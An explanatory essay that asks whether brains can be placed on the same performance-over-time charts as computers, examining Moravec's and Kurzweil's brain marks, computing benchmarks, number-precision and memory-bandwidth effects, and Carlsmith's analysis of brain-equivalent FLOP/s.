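# Whether brains and computers can be placed on one chart of performance over time

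## What the charts show and the terms needed to read them

A chart of computer performance plots each machine's year against how much computing it does per second, or how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. Since the 1980s, some of these charts have also marked brains, with an insect's near the machines of the day, a mouse's above it, and a human's higher still, at a level machines have not yet reached. The best-known versions come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology. People usually argue over where the human mark should go and when machines will pass it. Both arguments assume that a brain can be placed on that axis, which may not be possible.

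### Moravec's figures

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, put the history of machines and the rating of brains in separate figures. The historical figure shows about 150 computers, and no animals, from 1900 to 1997 by power divided by cost. This ratio rose a thousandfold in twenty years and later a thousandfold in ten. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the doubling time fell from about two years to one.

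The figure with the animals plots them alongside computers and special-purpose machines by speed and memory, with no dates. Its vertical axis is in MIPS, million instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Its horizontal axis is memory in megabytes. Moravec rates every entity by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. He puts an insect at about 1 MIPS and a human at 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He got the human number by scaling up from machine-vision programs that do a job like the retina's.

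In Moravec's figure *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998), an asterisk marks the universal computers, which people can program to imitate any other computing machine, given enough time and memory. Most of the other entities can't be programmed this way, and their ratings cover only what they already do. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rates 3 million MIPS for its chess chips and only a thousand MIPS for everything else. The gap is far wider for people. Moravec puts human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of one MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, which is about right for someone working through a program with pencil and paper. The human brain therefore has two ratings at least fourteen powers of ten apart, and the higher one can't be a speed measured by timing a person as they work through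 a program.

Moravec also used the marks to explain why earlier AI programs were so limited. By his account, the computers available to AI researchers stayed near 1 MIPS, "barely insect power", from 1960 to 1990 because budgets shrank as fast as prices. Researchers went from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. Power then rose past 100 MIPS by 1997, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. The history of budgets does not depend on the comparison with insects, but it explains the programs' limits only if an insect's 1 MIPS rating carries information about what a 1 MIPS program can do.

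### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's chart, which reached a wide public with his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, plots the calculations per second (cps) that 1,000 dollars buys against the year. Lines across the chart mark the levels for an insect brain, a mouse brain, one human brain and all human brains. According to *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), the machine data cover 49 calculators and computers. Kurzweil (2007) described the points to an audience, starting in the lower left corner with the data-processing equipment of the 1890 US census, followed by relay machines for wartime code-breaking, the vacuum-tube computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and then transistors and integrated circuits.

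By his count, speed per unit cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a formula to these points, which he printed again in the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*. With S for the cps that 1,000 dollars buys and Y for the year, it is

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.40^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

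This gives 10⁻⁵ cps for 1900, or about one calculation a day, and about 2.5 billion cps for 2000. The exponent grows exponentially, so the growth rate keeps rising. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth, and all the crossing dates depend on it.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil set the human level at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps and the level for all humans, counted as ten billion brains, at 2 × 10²⁶. A thousand dollars would buy the first around 2023 and the second around 2049, though elsewhere in the essay he wrote that personal computers would reach the human level "by around 2020". The 2005 appendix halves both levels, to 10¹⁶ and 10²⁶, but keeps the same dates. Under the formula, a factor of two shifts the dates by less than a year, so keeping them introduces little error. The appendix also gives a much higher figure, 10¹⁹ cps, for a simulation that includes the important nonlinear behaviour of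 every neuron and every connection. Kurzweil based his dates on the lower figure, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does.

The kind of calculation plotted changes at 2000, although the smooth curve doesn't show it. According to the 2001 essay, values from 2000 onward assume the kind of calculation needed to simulate a neural connection. Kurzweil took this to be at least 100 times cheaper than calculation on an ordinary processor, a factor he equated with about six years of progress. The curve therefore follows machines that people built and sold up to 2000, then becomes a projection for hardware suited to imitating brains.

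Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) redrew the machine part. The new graph starts in 1939 and shows the best computations per second per constant 2023 dollar, where the earlier one used a thousand dollars. Its title, axes and caption concern machines only. The figure rises from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar to about half a trillion, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the book in Kurzweil's words. He now describes the result as a roughly straight line on the logarithmic scale, doubling about every sixteen months. The earlier curve bent upward, and in 2001 he said it was already doubling every year. Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass for human in a text conversation (the Turing test) by 2029, and he still expects the singularity, his name for the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence,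 around 2045.

### Reading the axis

All these charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. In Moravec's animal figure, each division is a factor of a thousand. An ordinary axis would squash the small values together at the bottom. If it were a metre tall with Moravec's human at the top, his insect would be ten nanometres from the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, steady doubling makes a straight line, and doubling that gets faster makes a line that bends upward. A reader who redrew the 1999 chart for the Foresight Institute's *Progress in computational power* found such an upward bend.

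Distances on a logarithmic axis represent ratios. Placing the human brain two powers of ten above a machine therefore means that the brain has a hundred times the machine's performance. This claim makes sense only if the two are commensurable, meaning that the same scale can measure both, as it can for a mile and a kilometre but not for a mile and an hour.

A machine's point on the chart is based on its speed, price and year. Somebody either timed the machine or took its speed from the specifications. A brain mark is the height at which someone draws a brain on the chart. Nobody has timed a brain on a standard program, so people infer the number from what brains do or what they contain. The number doesn't belong to a particular year, so it makes sense to draw it as a horizontal line across the whole chart.

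The brain has no price, which matters for Kurzweil's version of the chart because its axis is computing per 1,000 dollars. That figure is a choice about the buyer's budget and has nothing to do with the brain, but changing it changes the date when computers reach the fixed brain mark of 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his formula, that date is around 2013 for a million-dollar machine, 2023 for a thousand-dollar machine and 2037 for one cent's worth of hardware.

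Kurzweil argued that errors in the mark hardly matter, because even an estimate that is off by orders of magnitude shifts the date by only a few years. His formula partly supports this. Raising the mark from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ moves the crossing from about 2023 to about 2031. The shift is larger when the curve is less steep. With a steady doubling every sixteen months, the rate in the 2024 book, the same thousandfold error moves the crossing by a little over thirteen years.

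It also covers only one kind of error. In *Singularity missed*, a short post, Filip Piekniewski (2024), an AI researcher who is sceptical of Kurzweil's forecasts, accepts the curve for the machines but objects to the labels. According to him, the usual defence is that the labels may slide a little left or right but must sit somewhere on the line. He remarks that people typically don't ask whether it makes sense to put brains on the chart in the first place, and he goes on to test the insect label against real drones. Sliding a label can correct a brain's height on the chart only if the brain has a height on that axis.

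The insect label suggests that the problem is more than a small shift. Piekniewski gives 2001 as the year in which Kurzweil's thousand-dollar computer reaches the insect level. Kurzweil's formula gives about 4.5 billion calculations per second for that year, while Moravec's insect needs 1 MIPS, a million instructions per second. If the date is right, the two estimates for the insect differ by a factor of more than four thousand, while those for the human differ by a factor of only one or two hundred. Some of the gap may come from the units, since a calculation and an instruction need not be the same amount of work, but a simple difference in units would produce the same mismatch for both insects and humans.

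### Operations, neurons and spikes

These charts count operations. An operation is whatever step the analyst chooses to treat as basic, so multiplying two long numbers is one operation for someone who counts multiplications and thousands for someone who counts transistor switches. Moravec counts instructions, and Kurzweil counts "calculations", a looser term. Most of the recent work uses floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores with a fraction and an exponent, as in 6.2 × 10⁵. FLOP without the "/s" is a total, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a thousand seconds does 10¹⁸ FLOP.

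A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from many other cells and sends its own signal down a long fibre. This signal, called a spike, is an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and is fired either in full or not at all. A synapse is a junction where a spike in one neuron affects another neuron, usually by triggering the release of a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Neuroscientists regard these changes as a large part of how animals learn.

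A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and it runs on about 20 watts. In 2001, Kurzweil used rounder numbers, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. An anatomist can check the number of neurons and, with more difficulty, the number of connections. The 200 can't be checked this way, because microscopes show synapses and electrodes detect spikes, but neither can show a calculation. Someone has to decide whether an event at a synapse counts as one calculation, ten or a thousand, and the brain's value on the chart changes in proportion.

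### Three readings of a brain mark

When a chart places the human brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, that figure can mean at least three things, and all three appear in Kurzweil's writing.

One kind of figure is a replacement rating, the number of operations per second that would be enough for a computer with the right software to do what the brain does. Moravec's rating is of this kind, and so is Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10¹⁶, which he derived from the requirements for simulating the function of all brain regions. A replacement rating describes a computer, and the brain only defines the job that the computer has to do.

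Another is the amount of computing that the brain itself does. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that most of the brain's calculations take place in its connections, at about 200 per second in each. This is a claim about biology, and its truth doesn't depend on whether computers exist.

The computing a machine needs to replace a system can be much less or much more than the computing the system itself does. A person's brain fires billions of spikes while adding two eight-digit numbers, but a pocket calculator does the same job in a handful of steps, so replacing that one skill takes very little computing compared with the activity in the brain. A storm does nothing we would normally count as arithmetic, yet forecasters need a supercomputer to simulate it. So even if replacing the brain took a large amount of computing, that would not prove that the brain does a large amount of computing, or any.

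The last reading treats the chart as a forecast of when the line of machines will cross the brain mark. In a talk reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, Kurzweil said that he used the price-performance data in 1999 to predict human-level intelligence in computers by 2029. The 2045 date also depends on brain marks. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument in its article *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The argument starts with the computing that 1,000 dollars will buy in the early 2030s, scales that up to the world's yearly spending on computers, and finds the decade in which one year's production is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. "All human intelligence" here means a brain mark multiplied by the number of people.

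A forecast of when machines will match people depends on more than an estimate of the computing power needed to do what a brain does. The hardware trend must also continue, and somebody must write or train the software. Kurzweil conceded the point about software in 2001, when he called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. Machines could therefore reach the estimated computing power on schedule and still not match people, because the software was missing. They could also match people well before then if the estimate was too high.

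## What the vertical axis measures for computers

A chart of computer performance needs a common scale for the machines before anyone can add a brain to it. A chart that starts in 1900 has to compare adding machines, relay computers and microprocessors, which never ran the same programs and in most cases couldn't have.

### Why benchmarks replaced MIPS

A processor's clock ticks at a fixed rate, and each instruction takes one or more ticks. To get a MIPS rating, an engineer divides the ticks per second by the average number of ticks per instruction, then by a million. A computer that executes 10 million instructions in 2 seconds rates 5 MIPS, regardless of what the instructions do.

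Instructions differ in how much work they do. Suppose one processor can multiply two numbers in a single instruction, while another can only add. To multiply 4,182 by 12, a simple program on the second processor adds 4,182 twelve times. That processor could run five times as many instructions per second as the first and still finish later. The length of the numbers matters too, since a 16-bit machine needs at least four additions to add two 64-bit numbers, while a 64-bit machine needs only one. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) compares using MIPS to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed, fuel economy and safety.

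Engineers got around this by timing whole programs, called benchmarks. One of them, Dhrystone, is a short program from 1984. Manufacturers divided a machine's Dhrystone score by that of the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from the late 1970s, and gave the result in "MIPS". A 10 MIPS machine therefore ran Dhrystone ten times as fast as the VAX, however many instructions it used. Readers of a long series in MIPS need to allow for this change from counting instructions to comparing speeds.

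Later benchmarks used many programs. The 2000 edition from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) had 12 programs that work mainly with whole numbers, including a chess player and a compiler, and 14 that use floating-point arithmetic, including a crash simulation and a face recogniser. The measured rate of progress still depends on which programs are used. According to *Fundamentals of Computer Design*, a textbook chapter, microprocessor performance grew by about 35% a year until the mid-1980s and 58% a year after that, and performance on floating-point programs grew even faster.

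Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can also give different results. For *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), Nordhaus and Eric Weese compared two tests of office software on the same 30 personal computers, sold over eleven months. The scores for individual machines were closely correlated, but one test showed performance per dollar improving by 38% a year and the other by 24%. The publishers of the tests couldn't explain the difference. Over the ten years to 2002, one of these tests gave 52% a year, while Nordhaus's own index gave 62%. These are logarithmic rates, so the improvement factor over the decade was about 2.7 times as large on Nordhaus's index as on the test.

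This error is small on a chart that covers many powers of ten. The bigger difficulty is placing machines on one scale when no single benchmark can test them all.

### From a clerk to a microprocessor

Nordhaus's index goes back to calculation by hand. Its unit is the performance of a clerk who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. All other ratings are multiples of this unit.

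For the early machines, he borrowed a formula from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec defined computing power as the information a machine produces per second, where an outcome carries more information the harder it is to predict. In the version Nordhaus printed in 2007, the formula is

power = (6 + log₂M + W/2) ÷ ((7A + T)/8)

M is the memory in bits, W is the length in bits of the numbers the machine handles, A is the time in seconds for an addition, and T is the time for a multiplication. The top line estimates the information in one step. Doubling the memory adds only one bit to that estimate, because the machine then has twice as many places to choose from. The bottom line is the average time per step, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

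The clerk works with five-digit numbers (16.6 bits), and Nordhaus assumes a memory of one digit (3.3 bits). The numerator is about 16 bits and the denominator about 16 seconds, so the clerk's power is 1.

The same formula can rate the Z3, a relay machine that Konrad Zuse completed in Berlin in 1941. It stored 64 numbers of 22 bits each, and Nordhaus lists it at 1.7 additions or 0.3 multiplications per second. The formula gives about 27 bits per step and 0.93 seconds per step, which makes the Z3 equal to about 29 clerks. On addition alone, it was equal to only 12. The formula's figure is higher because it also includes the Z3's faster multiplication, longer numbers and larger memory.

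For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, Nordhaus mainly used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also counts the time spent on input and output. Knight based his weights on the instructions that IBM machines executed in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. These counts are better evidence than Moravec's assumed seven-to-one ratio, but Nordhaus could not find Knight's data, so nobody can recheck this part of the series.

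Nordhaus used the VAX to connect the formulas to the benchmarks. He scaled Moravec's formula to match the VAX's benchmark rating of 1 MIPS, or about 150 million clerks. Rating a later computer then requires only its benchmark score relative to the VAX. His index rates a 1.7 GHz Dell personal computer at 410 billion clerks, or about 2,700 VAXes.

| Machine | How it gets its rating | Rating in clerks |
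|---|---|---|
| Clerk with pencil and paper | Sets the unit | 1 |
| Zuse Z3, 1941 | Moravec's formula | about 29 |
| VAX 11/780 | Joins the formulas to the benchmarks | about 150 million |
| Dell PC, 1.7 GHz | Benchmarks relative to the VAX | about 410 billion |

Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus had a colleague test the Dell directly. It did a trillion five-digit additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications of three-digit numbers in 60 seconds. With these times, Moravec's formula gave 470 billion clerks, close to the 410 billion from the chain.

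This is good evidence that the splices are consistent, but the test depends on the same formula as the early part of the index. On five-digit addition alone, the Dell was about 22 billion times as fast as the clerk, so the index rates it almost twenty times higher than its adding speed would. Both figures are valid, since the index measures more than adding speed.

Moravec's formula rates every machine by the same few specifications, which cover addition, multiplication, number length and memory. These specifications are available for nearly all computers since 1940, but they leave out every other aspect of performance. Nordhaus changed his measure as computers took on new work. His later ratings therefore better reflect what people use computers for, but his earliest and latest ratings measure performance on different tasks.

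The Hollerith tabulator, the census machine from 1890, is at the lower left of Kurzweil's curve. It could count people in categories, and in a government test it processed about one card every two seconds, but it couldn't subtract, multiply or divide. In his 2002 table, Nordhaus nevertheless rates it at nearly ten times a person calculating by hand, partly because he enters its number length as 288 bits, the number of places for a hole on a census card. The number of hole positions is little indication of how well the tabulator would do a clerk's other work.

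Early machines can't be compared with modern ones on tasks that only modern ones can do. The tabulator couldn't have run a SPEC program at any speed, so there is no ratio to calculate. Nordhaus argues that his index probably understates progress, since an index based on today's tasks would have risen faster. That is reasonable if the question is how much better computers have become. But it also means that the total improvement from the clerk to 2006, a factor of about two trillion in his index, depends on which tasks he chose and when he switched between them.

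Nordhaus measures performance in "computations per second", which he abbreviates to CPS, much like Kurzweil's cps. To rate supercomputers, he counted each floating-point operation as about 475 of these units. A brain mark of 10¹⁶ from Kurzweil's chart would therefore mean something quite different on Nordhaus's.

### Tuomi and Kurzweil on the exponential curve

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue, and in 1975 he lowered his predicted rate. People have since used "Moore's law" for the growth of processor speed, the falling price of computing and much else. Ilkka Tuomi objected in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that many of these uses go far beyond Moore's assumptions, which concerned the cheapest way to manufacture chips. The economist Arnold Kling quotes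 Tuomi in *The Pessimist* as saying that "strictly speaking there is no such Law".

Kurzweil's curve plots computing per dollar, not transistor counts. Transistor counts can't be used to measure the speed of a relay machine, and doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't necessarily double the speed at which it runs programs. These limits would be a serious problem for Kurzweil's curve if it were an extension of Moore's law, but he treats integrated circuits, the technology Moore described, as only the fifth technology on the curve. On his view, the curve can continue after Moore's law ends if a sixth technology takes over.

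Nordhaus's data support Kurzweil on this point. The cost of a computation fell by 37% a year between 1945 and 1980, a decline that began well before chips existed. From 1982 to 2001, computer power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply. Moore's law and the growth of computing power are therefore different trends, so evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

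Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree about the shape of the curve. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for the early machines implies a thousandfold improvement between 1910 and 1940. Nordhaus found a gain of perhaps ten times from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, and no clear trend in price before about 1945. He warns that estimates for the early machines can differ by a factor of three, but an error of that size is too small to explain the difference.

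For a decade after 1945, the price of computing halved about every eighteen months. The halving time rose to about three years between 1975 and 1985, fell to eleven months in the following decade, and then rose to about fourteen months. In Kurzweil's formula, the growth rate rises smoothly throughout. Nordhaus's series looks more like a sudden break in the 1940s followed by fast but uneven growth.

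The two series also share some of their data, so when the charts agree, it is partly because they include the same machines. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, the source notes for Kurzweil's chart, includes Moravec's computer data. Nordhaus also started from Moravec's data, but he went back to the original sources because some of the entries were inaccurate.

Tuomi's general complaint still applies to Kurzweil's curve in one respect. A curve of "calculations" can keep rising because machines get better at the same calculation, or because the person drawing it starts counting an easier one. Kurzweil started counting an easier one in 2000, when he switched to the calculations used in neural simulation. Chipmakers now offer a similar choice between harder and easier calculations on a single chip.

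### One chip at four levels of precision

Floating-point operations, like instructions, vary in size, because the numbers they work on can be longer or shorter. A 64-bit number keeps about 16 significant decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values, and a 4-bit format at most 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them at once. They also have to be rounded more, which neural networks can often tolerate but a program that tracks a spacecraft usually can't.

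NVIDIA's B200, which the company announced in 2024, is an accelerator, a chip that does a great deal of arithmetic in parallel. NVIDIA gives roughly these peak rates for it:

| Number format | Peak FLOP/s | Compared with 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 32-bit | 7.5 × 10¹³ | 2 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 120 |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 240 |

The same chip therefore has four heights on the chart, and the highest is 2.4 powers of ten above the lowest. Chipmakers sometimes double the low-precision figures in advertisements by assuming that half the numbers are zeros in a set pattern, which the chip can skip.

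In the B300, the successor to the B200, NVIDIA raised the 4-bit rate by about half but cut most of the 64-bit circuits, leaving a 64-bit rate of only a little over 10¹² FLOP/s. The chip's 4-bit rate is about 10,000 times its 64-bit rate, a wider gap than on the B200. The B300 therefore continues the upward trend on a chart of 4-bit arithmetic but falls to about a thirtieth of the B200's level on a 64-bit chart.

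No fixed factor converts a rate in one number format to a rate in another. A 64-bit circuit can multiply two 4-bit numbers, but most of the circuit is unused. A 4-bit circuit can contribute to a 64-bit multiplication, though this takes many steps and extra work to combine the results. The relevant rate depends on the precision the program needs, so a mark at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is ambiguous without a number format. The B200 reaches nine times that rate at 4 bits and less than a twentieth of it at 64 bits.

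### The memory wall

Peak rates are also calculated as if the numbers were already at the arithmetic circuits. In practice the chip has to fetch most of them from memory, and the circuits sit idle if memory can't supply them fast enough.

The B200's memory can deliver about 8 trillion bytes per second, or a trillion 64-bit numbers. A program that uses each number for only one multiplication and one addition runs at 2 trillion FLOP/s, about a twentieth of the chip's 64-bit peak. With 4-bit numbers, sixteen times as many arrive per second, but the program still reaches less than half a percent of the 4-bit peak. Going from 64 bits to 4 therefore makes this kind of program sixteen times as fast, while the chip's peak rises by a factor of 240.

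Programs differ in how often they reuse a number. When a computer multiplies two tables of numbers, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, it uses every entry a thousand times, so it can fetch a block of entries once and keep its circuits busy for a long time. When most entries are zero, as in many physical simulations, the program stores only the nonzero entries and uses each once or twice per pass.

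Two standard tests for supercomputers represent these extremes. LINPACK solves a large set of linear equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation, so it reuses numbers heavily. HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) solves equations that each contain only a few of the unknowns, so it spends most of its time fetching numbers. In the June 2025 rankings, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, came first in both, with 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on LINPACK and 1.74 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG. The results differ by a factor of 100, even though both tests ran on the same machine and use 64-bit arithmetic. If a calculation on Kurzweil's chart means a 64-bit floating-point operation, El Capitan reaches 174 times his human level on LINPACK and 1.74 times that level on HPCG.

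Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed for decades, and engineers call the widening gap the memory wall. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of efforts to simulate brains, reports that peak FLOP/s grew about threefold every two years. Over each two-year period, memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, grew by a factor of 1.6, and the bandwidth of the links between chips (the interconnect) grew by a factor of 1.4.

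| | Growth every two years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3× | about 240× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | about 10× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4× | about 5× |

At these rates, a program that depends entirely on memory gets ten times faster in a decade, while peak FLOP/s grows by a factor of 240. A chart of peak FLOP/s would therefore overstate that program's progress by a factor of more than 20. For programs that spend their time passing messages between chips, the factor is about 45. Some researchers therefore rate machines by communication instead, for example in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine follows the links in a network.

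Better software can narrow the gap by arranging the work so that the chip reuses each number more often, but how much this helps depends on the problem. A program that simulates a brain may need to look up a huge number of connections and do little arithmetic on each, so LINPACK may be a poor guide to its speed.

### What a common axis can support

The choice of benchmark changes the details of the curve but not the overall rise, which spans twelve powers of ten. Nordhaus compared his index with addition speed for machines from 1900 to 1978, and the two grew at nearly the same rate. A modern computer is vastly faster than a relay machine on any program that both can run.

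Forecasting when computers will match a brain requires a more precise measure of performance. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, the factor of 100 between El Capitan's two scores shifts the date by almost nine years, and the factor of 10,000 between the B300's slowest and fastest number formats shifts it by nearly eighteen. The factor of 100 is also as large as the gap between Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁴, and Kurzweil's, 10¹⁶, so two people could agree on how much computing a brain needs and still disagree about whether a given machine provides it.

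Naming the workload largely solves the problem. It makes sense to say that one machine solves a particular set of equations to the same accuracy as another, but a hundred times as fast or for a hundredth of the price. Anyone can check this by running the program on both. Placing a brain on the chart in FLOP/s likewise requires specifying the program, the precision and the amount of data it has to move.

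## What it means to give a brain a number of operations per second

Moravec rates a brain by the smallest universal computer that could mimic its behaviour, much as an insurer values a house by the cost of replacing it. His figure of 100 million MIPS is the speed that computer would need, and it does not imply that the brain itself executes instructions.

A chart puts the number of operations per second a computer would need to replace a brain on the same axis as the measured speeds of machines. A reader will naturally take a brain and a computer at the same height to be equal, but the brain's figure doesn't show that they are.

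### A conversion that works in one direction

Moravec's figures for brains and computers can't be converted back and forth the way miles and kilometres can. They equate one brain with a computer running at 100 million MIPS. But a person calculating by hand manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, so replacing that computer would take more than 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) people, even if they could divide the work perfectly.

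Deep Blue fails the same check by a smaller margin. Its performance was equivalent to 3 million MIPS for chess but only a thousand MIPS for everything else. A general-purpose computer would therefore need 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, and it would take 3,000 Deep Blues to match that computer on other tasks.

Deep Blue's chess chips are rated at three trillion instructions per second because a general-purpose computer would need that many to match them. The chips themselves process chess moves directly in their circuits. Their rating is high partly because general-purpose computers are inefficient. Moravec notes that such a computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for the task. If the brain is specialised in a similar way, its rating is also inflated by this inefficiency, and nobody knows by how much.

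Two general-purpose computers can run each other's programs. They also lose some performance on a round trip, because each has to translate the other's instructions, but the loss is tiny compared with a factor of 10^14.

### What a common scale requires

A scale has to order things transitively, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. On a chart where distances represent ratios, the scale also needs a unit that gives "ten times as much" a meaning.

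Moravec's ratings always have a transitive order because they are numbers, but that order can depend on the reference computer. Suppose one job needs a million multiplications per second and another needs 5 million additions. On a computer that multiplies in a single instruction, the jobs need 1 MIPS and 5 MIPS. On a computer that takes twelve additions to do each multiplication, they need 12 MIPS and 5 MIPS. The multiplying job's rating goes from a fifth of the adding job's to more than twice as much, although neither job has changed. The ratings therefore give a definite order and definite ratios only for a named type of computer.

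Even then, the chart ranks only the computers needed. People usually want to learn from it whether a higher entity can do the work of a lower one. A computer can do the work of a lower-ranked computer of the same design if it has enough memory. But the human brain, eight powers of ten above a 1 MIPS computer, can't do arithmetic as fast as that computer, and the computer can't do what the brain does, so neither ranks above the other by this test.

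"Matches" isn't transitive if it only means that two machines are equally good at some job. Deep Blue matches a 3-million-MIPS computer at chess, and that computer might be just powerful enough to replace a hypothetical special-purpose machine for forecasting the weather. Deep Blue and the weather machine can't do each other's jobs, but the chart would put all three machines at the same height.

Ratios between brains run into a similar difficulty. Moravec rates a human brain 100 million times as high as an insect's. This could mean that a computer big enough to replace one person could replace 100 million insects, if it had enough memory, but not that 100 million insects could replace a person, because the ratio compares the computers that would replace the brains rather than the brains themselves.

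It is still useful to compare a machine's speed with the speed it would need to do a brain's work. If a certain type of computer would need to run 10¹⁴ instructions per second to do that work, and a machine of that type runs at 10¹², the machine is a hundred times too slow. This comparison is meaningful as long as the job and the type of machine are fixed, but it doesn't imply that the brain is a hundred times as fast as the machine.

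### Why universality doesn't settle the speed

Universality means that if a program can reproduce the brain's behaviour at all, a universal computer with enough time and memory can run it. This does not guarantee that a computer at the same height on the chart as the brain can imitate the brain.

A 1 MIPS computer with enough memory could run a program that needs 100 million MIPS to run in real time, but it would take about three years to do one second's work. A patient person with unlimited paper could follow the same program by hand, but at less than one instruction per second, that second's work would take more than three million years. Both would succeed in the sense that matters for universality, so the one-way relation in Moravec's ratings appears only when the imitator has to work in real time.

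The speed a computer needs to finish a task in a given time depends on the program it runs. A computer can add the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time, which takes almost a billion additions. It can also get the same answer in three operations, by adding one to a billion, multiplying the result by a billion, and dividing by two. Someone who had seen only the slow method would greatly overestimate the speed required.

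Moravec's definition is based on the smallest computer that could do what a brain does. To find that computer, he would need the most efficient program for the job, which nobody knows. If his scaling is right, the machine-vision programs he started from can show that a computer is big enough, but a smaller one might also work.

### Enough, the minimum and equal

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, examined this difference in detail in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software.

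He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. The deadline adds a speed requirement, which universality lacks. Consciousness and personal identity don't count as tasks, so a computer could meet his standard whether or not it had either. If a task also needs a body, he counts only the brain's part.

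Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth, but not absurd amounts of either. Without that limit, a computer could store an answer to every possible input and do almost no arithmetic. The FLOP/s a task needs therefore depend on how much memory the computer can use, and a single number on a chart can't show both.

Carlsmith explains what he was looking for with an analogy. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. The only bridge they know of is an old one nearby. If it is brick, they can count the bricks, and if it is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. They might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough.

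This conclusion doesn't establish the minimum number of bricks. A better design might need only 60,000, and studying the old bridge won't rule that out. If the old bridge is steel, we can't say how many bricks are equal to it until someone specifies whether they mean equal in weight, strength, price or something else.

The evidence for each claim is different. A working program that meets the standard proves that the amount of computing it uses is enough, even if someone later finds a more efficient program. A claim about the minimum covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of, so a single program that meets the standard with less computing refutes it. A claim that a brain and a computer are equal requires a quantity that both have. Carlsmith says it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required. His main conclusion, that 10¹⁵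 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, is not a claim about equality.

The brain might still help us estimate the minimum. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the study, expected the brain to do at least some tasks almost as efficiently as possible, and to use most of its resources on them. If so, a computer couldn't do those tasks with far fewer operations, and a figure based on the brain would be near the minimum for the whole set of tasks. Carlsmith didn't investigate this. Showing it would require an example of such a task and an argument that no shortcut exists, which is hard to give even for many ordinary computing problems.

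### Carlsmith's four meanings of "equivalent"

When Carlsmith began, he thought there might be an agreed meaning for "the brain's FLOP/s" that he hadn't come across, but he came to doubt it. In an appendix, he sorts the possible meanings into four groups and asks whether they pick out a single number, whether they depend on an arbitrary choice, and whether they help predict when people will build AI that matches human performance.

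He takes another check from Christiano that is especially useful for a chart. The check is to apply the concept to a computer whose speed is already known, such as NVIDIA's V100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the concept measures how much computing a system does, it should give about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100.

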